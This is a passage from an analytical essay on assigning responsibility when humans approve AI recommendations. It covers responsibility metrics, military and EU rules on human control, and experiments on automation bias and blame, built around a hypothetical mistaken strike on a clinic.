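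The shift supervisor had a reasonable argument for this. In the scenario, the supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation includes only two options, flushing and climbing. By the same figures, any check that cost less than about 11 shekels would have been worthwhile for an operator who had doubts, and a phone call might well have cost less than that. The operator's share was zero partly because the model left out the call. Leaving the analyst's folder out of a model of the clinic strike would excuse her in the same way.

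The measure is also a poor guide to the quality of someone's work. An analyst who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 percent. If a careful analyst and an excellent machine are both nearly always right, they nearly always agree, so her share is close to zero, the same as a colleague's who approves everything unread. A low share is a reason to look into how someone works, but it doesn't prove that they approve outputs without checking them.

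### Testing the measure

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on students at Tel Aviv University, 60 in one experiment and 30 in another. The students played quality-control workers judging from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. A red or green signal showed a classification system's classification of the product. The experimenters controlled how well a student could do alone by varying how much the lengths of good and defective products overlapped. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two systems, and the experimenters measured the second 50.

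| Student's ability | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Low (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Low (second experiment) | Strong, but much readier to report defects | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, but the predictions were not always close. In both experiments, students of low ability with a strong system had more than three times the predicted share. They overestimated themselves and overruled the system so often that they did worse than they would have by always following its signal.

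This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect civilians by increasing the human share, because a person can increase their share by making the decisions worse. However, the result may not apply to targeting, because the students were not tired or frightened, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right, which target analysts seldom do.

### Single decisions and newer models

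An average share is of limited use to a board investigating one strike. For single events, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) uses two scores. One measures how much the person's own information, rather than the machine's, shaped what they should have believed. The other measures how reasonable their action was.

In their worked case, a warning system reports a problem. The probability of a problem is 72 percent based on that report alone and 1 percent based only on the human's own observation. Combining the two correctly gives 8 percent, much closer to the human's figure, so the human's share of the information is 79 percent. The human ignores the warning, and there turns out to be a problem. The decision still gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, because ignoring the warning was the better choice given the available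 information. A person can therefore have most of the causal responsibility for a bad outcome without having done anything unreasonable.

The reasonableness score depends on the units of the payoffs, because it compares options by raising the number *e* to the power of their expected values. In the worked case, acting on the warning scores practically zero. Dividing every payoff by ten, as when counting in tens of dollars instead of dollars, raises that score to about 0.2. The score therefore ranks the options reliably but doesn't reliably measure the size of the gap between them.

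Recent work has extended both approaches. Saad and Meyer, in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, adapt the information measure to decisions in which conditions change as people act, which the 2018 version could not handle. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses structural models like Chockler and Halpern's, with two kinds of "what if" question. In an *interventional* question, an investigator changes one input directly and leaves its background alone, as in "What if the AI system had not suggested the clinic?" In a *backtracking* question, the investigator considers what would have had to be different earlier for the input to change. In the clinic case, the most likely answer is that someone would have corrected the label, which leads the investigator from the software back to the clerk.

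### Duty, fault and payment

None of these numbers measures fault. The charity that opened the clinic and the officer who wrote the accurate label each have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the deaths. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, though they accept that moral judgements need both. A board has to look outside the model for the conditions of blame.

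A score also doesn't show what a person's duty was. Douer and Meyer warn that calling people responsible for outcomes they contributed very little to may expose them to unjustified liability and self-blame. This is fair to the cheese factory's operator if obeying the alert really was the best policy. It would be too generous to an analyst who was supposed to check the software and stopped, since her share is low because she neglected her duty. Comparing a person's actual share with the share a careful person in the same post would have had helps distinguish these cases. If a careful analyst would have had 60 percent and this one had 2, she was probably not doing her job. If a careful analyst would also have had 2 percent, the people who designed the post have more to explain than she does.

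The law often decides who should pay without measuring each party's share of responsibility. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern point out that American courts can make Suzy pay the whole $100 if Billy has no money. They mention this because standard legal practice sometimes treats a degree of responsibility below 1 as irrelevant.

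Uncertainty about the cause leads to a similar conflict. In another of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises the chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent, and a neighbour catches a cold that costs him $300. The chance that the spraying caused it is one in three, so a payment proportional to the farmer's blame would be $100. But under the general civil rule that Douer and Meyer describe, the neighbour must show that the spraying was more likely than not the cause, so he would get nothing. If the spraying had raised the chance to 50 percent, he would get the full $300. A widow who could show only that an AI system had somewhat increased the rate of mistaken strikes would face the same difficulty.

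## What human-in-the-loop rules require, and the argument for them

A rule that requires a human in the loop seems to let a board of inquiry skip most of this arithmetic and start with whoever approved the decision. But the main legal texts contain fewer such rules than one might expect. US weapons policy and the United Nations talks deal mostly with weapons that can attack on their own. The European Union's AI Act covers a lot of decision-support software but excludes military uses. The AI system in the clinic case falls outside the Act and outside the main focus of the US policy and the UN talks.

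### The American directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's policy on developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The central requirement of the latest public version, from January 2023, is that the people who command and operate these weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on, and the weapon can then select individual targets. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

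A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person chose. The category also includes weapon systems whose software finds, points out or ranks possible targets, provided that the operator makes the selection. So the directive covers decision support that is part of a weapon system. It much less clearly covers a separate program like the Maven Smart System, which helps staff choose targets for many different weapons. The software in the clinic case suggests buildings and doesn't fire weapons, so the directive probably doesn't apply to it. Even if it did, the air force could point out that a person had selected the target.

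The wording may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that the government had not published a new version by late September.

### The UN talks

A group of government experts has for years discussed adding rules on lethal autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a report with possible elements of an agreement. The report describes these weapons as combinations of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".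 The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the ability to select a target without a human the core of the definition. Decision-support systems normally fall outside the definition because they leave the selection to a person, at least formally.

The boundary may be less firm than it looks. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which he takes to mean components the weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The final report requires only that the components operate together. The chair of the talks thought this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a separate program may analyse the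 data and any of several weapons may fire, and these roles can change from hour to hour. Because the definition depends on what the combination is *capable* of, the analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon.

If Sari is right, the air force could bring the clinic software under the definition by connecting it to drones that can fire without approval. The software might be covered even on days when a commander approved every strike.

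The experts came close to adopting more detailed rules on human control. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required human judgement and control and listed specific measures for achieving them. The draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) mentions two of the measures in a late draft: only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission limits, and it had to be possible to deactivate the weapon.

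The states had agreed that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), so everything stayed open until the end. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards. One would have required humans to review targets selected by AI, the closest the drafts came to a human-in-the-loop rule. Tan adds that they removed the requirement for predictable and reliable operation. They did this on the last day, in a closed meeting. Each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

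The adopted report still refers to human judgement and control, but states disagree about what that means. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says these references create no legal standards beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nonetheless describes the text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

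Those negotiations have not begun. At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority of states at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". On 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it will be binding. Because this requires consensus, any one state can block a binding result. The existing law of war still applies to these weapons, but the talks have added no binding rule about human approval.

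In a comparison of the two kinds of system published by SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider separate talks on decision support, because it raises problems that the weapons talks have barely explored. One of the Red Cross's proposals shows how much the two kinds of system also have in common. The Red Cross wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It worries about cases like a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then carries civilians again. The clinic building's use changed in a similar way. The proposed limit would have stopped an autonomous weapon from attacking an ordinary building that a militia used as a store. It would not have stopped a commander from approving the same attack on the advice of software that relied on the same old label.

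### The AI Act and a credit score

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers decision support in *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many tools for judging loan applications, job candidates and claims for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking or to miss what the machine doesn't flag. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

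For most systems, these rules do not require a person to approve each output. The main exception is systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts a system on the high-risk list from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. A company whose product supplies one input among many therefore has a reason to describe the product that way. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so a credit-scoring company can't use it.

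The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar excuse in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets. It argued that it only provided information and that lenders made the decisions. The argument mattered because EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and gives additional rights to people subject to them.

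The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the score worked, and not from the agency that did.

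Article 14 addresses what a person *can* do with an output, while the SCHUFA ruling addresses what the lender actually does with it. A bank could train its loan officers, give them an override button and still have them refuse nearly everyone with a poor score. The ruling's term "strongly" is vague, and a lender might follow a score closely because it is a good one. But the ruling prevents a company from avoiding its duties just because someone else signs the final letter.

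The ruling does not cover military targeting, but under its reasoning, a Lavender score that officers reportedly confirmed in about 20 seconds would probably count as the decision. An inquiry would then have to question the people who designed the score and chose the cutoff, as well as the officers.

### Meaningful human control

Because a human approval can be empty, many campaigners and some states call for *meaningful human control*. This is human involvement substantial enough that the outcome reflects human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood their role. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for it in the US Department of Defense's use of AI. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase an influential definition in 2018. They extended Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which depends on responding to reasons,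 from a single person to people working with machines. Their definition has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

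The clinic pipeline fails the tracking condition, even though several people had to approve the target. Everyone in it had a decisive reason not to attack a clinic, but the strike did not change when the building became one. Software that automatically rejected any building not reviewed in the past year would have done better on tracking, even with no human in that step.

Tracing is harder to judge. The commander understands that people will hold him responsible for a strike, but he may not know that the software never checks how old a label is. The developers know exactly what the software checks, but may not see themselves as answerable for strikes. In that case, the commander and developers together have all the understanding that tracing requires, but no one person does. A speaker who presented a revised draft at the United Nations talks made the related point that the people who control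 a system may not be those in the broader chain of command.

Both conditions leave much unspecified. People in one pipeline can have conflicting reasons, such as a planner's wish for speed and a lawyer's wish for caution, and someone has to decide which are relevant. It is also unclear how reliably a system has to respond to those reasons, since every pipeline sometimes fails. The account explains why a signature alone is poor evidence of control, but it leaves these questions open, so it is more useful to people designing a pipeline than to a board judging a single strike.

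### The argument from approval

The case for relying on human approval is seldom set out in full. A reasonable version is:

1. A person approved the decision.
2. The power to approve or refuse gave that person control over it.
3. The person knew enough about what went into it.
4. Anyone who had control over a decision and knew enough about it can fairly answer for it.
5. So the person who approved the decision can fairly answer for it.

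**A person approved the decision.** This premise is the easiest to guarantee. If the software can't release a strike order without an approval, the log always records who gave it, and the air force can't say that nobody approved the strike.

What the person approved is less certain. The commander thought he was approving an attack on a weapons store, and would never have considered approving one on a clinic. That doesn't fully excuse him, because he did approve an attack on that building, but the question becomes what he should have known. People can also approve only what reaches them. If a bank's software puts some loan applications at the bottom of a queue that staff never finish, those applicants are in effect turned away without anyone approving it. Similarly, if targeting software fails to suggest that a building belongs on the no-strike list, nobody has approved that omission.

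**Approval gave that person control.** The best argument for this premise is that the strike could not have gone ahead without the commander's approval, and he could have withheld it for any reason or none. He didn't need to have built the software or collected the intelligence to have this veto, just as an editor can refuse to print a story she didn't write.

But a veto is of little use without time to find a reason to use it. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to read a folder properly, she can read 32 in an eight-hour shift. A supervisor who gives her 100 has in effect decided that at least 68 will not be read properly. She can still refuse any target, but she can't tell which ones to refuse, and the supervisor has much of the control that the rule was supposed to give the analyst. The AI Act's requirements of authority and an override don't address this directly, because neither article sets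 a minimum time for each decision.

Overriding a machine can also be riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. A loan officer who rejects an applicant because of a poor score rarely has to defend the decision, while one who overrides the score may have to explain a default. Reviewers with such incentives still have control, and not all who give in should be excused, but they will probably use their veto less often than the rule's designers assumed. Experiments are needed to measure how well reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, since having permission to disagree doesn't show that they do.

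**The person knew enough.** Nobody who approves a complicated decision can check all of it, but this premise doesn't require that, because people can know things by relying on others. A surgeon who relies on a laboratory for a patient's blood type knows it well enough to operate. A commander whose target has passed several reviews may have better grounds for his belief about the building than if he had spent an hour studying photographs himself.

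The strength of those grounds depends on the reviews being independent. Suppose five people check each target and each catches 90 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if all five read the same faulty record, and whatever makes one miss an error makes the others miss it too, five checks catch no more errors than one would. Then 1 error in 10 gets through, which is 10,000 times as many, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before.

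Real pipelines are somewhere in between. The next table assumes that reviewers either all catch or all miss an error in a shared record, and that they catch or miss all other errors independently.

| Share of errors that are in a shared record | Errors that pass all five checks |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 100 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

So even if only one error in a hundred is in a shared record, the five checks miss about a hundred times as many errors as the commander might think. Adding more reviewers of the same record hardly helps. If all the errors are in that record, a sixth person who reads it still leaves 1 in 10 errors undetected. A sixth person who instead compares the building with a new photograph, and independently catches 90 percent of errors, reduces that to 1 in 100.

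The commander sees the same five approvals whether the checks were independent or all relied on one shared record, but the difference greatly affects what the commander can reasonably believe. Suppose that one suggested target in ten is wrong before any checks, as reportedly happened with Lavender, and that correct targets always pass. After five independent checks, about 1 approved target in 900,000 is wrong. After five checks of one shared record, 1 in 91 is wrong, so a list of eighty approved targets will contain almost one wrong building on average.

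Even the figure of 1 in 10 is optimistic for the clinic, because it depends on the record usually containing some sign of the error. A record that lists the building as a "weapons store" and looks complete may contain none. Most of the approvals in a targeting file, such as the lawyer's and the weaponeer's, are not checks on what the building is, so a commander who counts them as evidence that it is a weapons store is mistaken. He may be at fault for this, since a senior officer can be expected to know that his staff all use the same database.

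Article 14 mainly addresses whether people understand the system in general, such as its typical error rate, but a person approving a strike needs to know about one particular building. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and picking out the particular person or object. He argues that the duty concerns the actual target and lasts until someone has identified it, so switching on an autonomous weapon isn't enough to fulfil it.

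His division also applies to decision support. In the clinic case, the air force had gathered the right information, since the newer photograph was in the folder. The lawyer correctly judged the legal status of the building described in the file, and the crew hit the building they meant to hit. But nobody assessed whether the label was still reliable. The commander's approval depended on that assessment, yet his brief was not required to show that nobody had done it.

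The argument concludes that the person can fairly answer, and whether that follows depends on what "answer" means. If it means giving an explanation, the argument needs much less than its premises provide, since a board can fairly summon someone it later clears. The commander can tell the board how many targets he approved that day and what his brief left out. If "answer" means accepting blame or punishment, all the premises have to be true of the particular decision, and a rule that requires an approval guarantees only the first.

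The argument also assumes that there is somebody to answer to. The AI Act partly provides for this in civilian life. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can, in many high-risk cases, demand that the organisation explain the AI system's role in it. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the UN report gives a similar right to the family of someone killed in a strike. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, discusses the June 2026 memorandum, which places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. A superior officer can question a commander and end his career. But that superior may also have set the deadline that left the commander with eighty targets to approve before morning, and so may be judging a defence based on his own order.

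## How people review machine recommendations, and how they are blamed

Researchers have tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Others have studied who people blame when a human and a machine cause harm together. People who can't check a machine's advice tend to follow it, and observers tend to hold them responsible anyway.

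### Commission, omission and aversion

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as the analyst did when she confirmed the clinic as a target. An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The analyst would have made an omission error if the software had marked some buildings as possible medical sites and she had skipped the folder because the clinic wasn't among them.

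Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

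### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. They then usually received an opinion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random. They could change their answer, and did so 23 percent of the time.

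People with a moderate background in AI relied on the AI adviser most, changing 25 percent of their answers, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. Participants also changed their answers more often when the pictures were harder, and less often if they had done well while practicing.

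But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since about half of the advice was right. In practice rounds, participants had identified only 2.65 aircraft out of five on average, barely better than chance, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer. The curve, which shows how much people rely on AI, therefore can't show whether they rely on it too much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier experiment who had been to university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Only about half of the rounds contained wrong advice, so the chance of switching when the advice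 was wrong was about twice as high. Using a statistical model that adjusts for age, practice scores and other differences, they estimated this chance at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

This is encouraging for armed forces, though military training may not be the reason. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, and five practice rounds are too few to adjust precisely for skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022, when AI was less familiar.

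Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high. They count people as following advice only if they switch their answer. Their analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent ≈ 519), so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

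Kahn and colleagues tested only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. This is a serious gap for targeting, because analysts may never look at a building the software ranked low.

### When the evidence is gone

People do much worse when they can't check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulated drone missions, one in a laboratory with 135 participants and one online with 423. In each round, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

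In the first experiment, participants reversed their answers 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 72.1 percent for their first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. In the second, they reversed their answers 67.3 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. But nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they couldn't discover that its advice was worthless. Online participants rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own only 2.9. They were wrong to assume that an adviser with no known record was better than they were, though deferring to it would have been sensible if their ratings had been accurate.

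Participants in Holbrook's experiments reversed their answers far more often than the cadets did. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds with a disagreement, but a gap this large probably has to do with the evidence each group had. The cadets could look at the aircraft again, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. In the clinic case, the analyst had the folder, so her position was like the cadets'. The commander, who saw a brief, was closer to Holbrook's participants.

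Advice can also shift moral judgements, such as how to weigh soldiers' deaths against civilians' deaths. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months in a command simulation. They then faced a dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again.

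No group reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because they had another chance to answer. But the robot influenced 20 of 41 cadets and the human adviser 10 of 21, almost the same rate. A staff officer who repeats a machine's recommendation may therefore be about as persuasive as the machine, and the commander may not know where the recommendation came from.

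### Oversight in public agencies

Rules on human oversight mostly assume that reviewers will catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that evidence supports none of these approaches.

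An agency can get around the first kind of rule by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Discretion requires more of the reviewer, but officials often use it badly. Police in London believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, regularly overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, often to jail people the algorithm recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies gives a standard for recognising "meaningful" involvement.

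Green also objects that these rules make bad algorithms acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty tool by pointing out that an official may override it, and then blame that official when the tool fails.

His evidence shows that requiring a reviewer doesn't guarantee good review, but not that review is useless. He mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. An agency deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know whether the person and the algorithm together do better than the algorithm alone, but the policies seldom require anyone to find out.

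### What helps reviewers

The contrast between the aircraft and drone experiments suggests that independent evidence helps most. Information about testing can help too. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, while comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Experience with AI may also help people with little confidence in their own ability. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, these people chose correctly about 50 percent of the time if they had little background in AI and nearly 70 percent if they had a lot.

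Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best-designed explanations make people question a system's output and verify it for themselves. But explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a recommendation, which reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. However, their own participants committed to an answer before receiving the robot's, and most still reversed it when the two differed. Recording a first judgement may help little if the person has no grounds for defending it.

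Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions has a similar weakness. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone that repeatedly got into trouble. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action, then explained their choice. Their explanations were sensible, but their accuracy showed that they found the task hard. Every participant had to explain, so the experiment can't show whether explaining improved their choices. It suggests, though, that a reasonable-sounding justification is weak evidence of a good decision.

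The drone study also tested a more drastic remedy. The screen always showed six actions, and an AI system made six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the first nine rounds, the right action was always selectable. Cutting the choice from six to four or two made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants with only one option did better than everyone else, but they could only accept or reject the AI system's choice. Across all groups, participants rejected every available action in less than 2 percent of decisions.

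Better software can also make people worse at reviewing it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Even so, fewer errors may get through overall. If a system is wrong one time in ten and its reviewer catches half the errors, 5 percent of outputs are still wrong after review. If a better system is wrong one time in a hundred and its reviewer catches none of the errors, only 1 percent are. The second arrangement harms fewer people, even though its reviewer signs off on the outputs without improving them.

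### The moral crumple zone

Signing off on a machine's recommendation can still attract blame. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Elish described the *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system they only partly controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, but a moral crumple zone protects the system, and often the organisation behind it, at the human's expense.

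*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of an automated Uber car that struck and killed a person pushing a bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to identify the victim. The charge isn't unfair in itself, because a safety driver's job is to watch the road, but it would be unfair to blame only the driver.

Elish has a good explanation of why blame often falls on the human. If an autopilot does everything its certification requires, then officially it hasn't malfunctioned, and in her words "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot". The clinic software likewise combined its records as designed. An inquiry that checked only whether each component had worked properly would find fault with the analyst but not the software.

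*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out that an operator's failure to step in is often the most obvious cause of an accident, even if the operator isn't the most culpable. To judge whether blaming the operator is fair, it proposes asking whether the job demanded too much or made conflicting demands. For example, an analyst might have to check every target carefully and also clear a hundred in a shift.

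Military operators may have to decide too quickly, or may be slow to question a system that has rarely required their intervention. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) warns that blaming them for the resulting civilian deaths can cause *moral injury*, a lasting psychological harm from involvement in something a person considers deeply wrong.

The philosopher John Danaher argues that people may also blame the wrong person because they want someone punished for a serious harm, even when nobody deserves it. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot, either a human or an AI system, that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both cases. If people are just as outraged when a machine kills, they may also be just as eager to see someone punished. But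 Kneer and Christen also review earlier studies in which people blamed machines as much as humans or more, so a human doesn't always take the blame.

### Who gets the blame in experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. The pair had made a harmful mistake, and nothing in the story showed which of them was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the employee). In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

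| Mistake | Who the employee was | Score with a human partner | Score with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first study) | The participant | 41 | 48 |
| Falsified financial information | Someone else | 51 | About 65 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 54 | 65 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay | The participant | 48 | 59 |
| Discrimination (fourth study) | Someone else | 55 | 64 |
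| Discrimination (fourth study) | The participant | 45 | 56 |

The employee's score was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner in every comparison. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants seeing the AI system as less free to choose, and so assigning more of the responsibility to the person. In the study that measured this perceived autonomy, it accounted for about 5 of the 12 points, which leaves much of the effect unexplained.

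The scale divides responsibility between the human and the AI, so it can't show whether participants blamed the human more or the AI less. In the first study, participants still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister their hypotheses, and all the stories were about banks. But the effect appeared in every study, even when participants had to accept more responsibility themselves.

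Carro and Lagnado used separate scales for the human and the AI system and found that either could get more of the blame. In their stories, one party gives an instruction and the other hacks bank accounts. These are the average blame ratings out of 100:

| Story | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A human tells an AI system to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| An AI system tells a human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
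| A human tells an AI system to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| An AI system tells a human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed the AI system more than the human only when the AI system had chosen the crime. In the same role, a human always got more blame than an AI system. These results are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues. People seem to blame whoever chose the wrongful act, and they tend to assume the human chose it if the story doesn't make this clear. A commander who formally approves a strike will therefore usually appear to have chosen it.

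Blame also depends on who else appears in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the user as less of a cause of the harm, while their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. In another version of the third story, the AI system consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user acted no differently. A news report about the clinic that mentioned only the analyst and "the AI" might make her look much guiltier than one that also described the database and the lapsed reviews.

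### How responsible reviewers feel

Reviewers sometimes feel less responsible than others think they are. At the end of the drone study, participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six options, who felt about equally responsible. The one-option group also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome.

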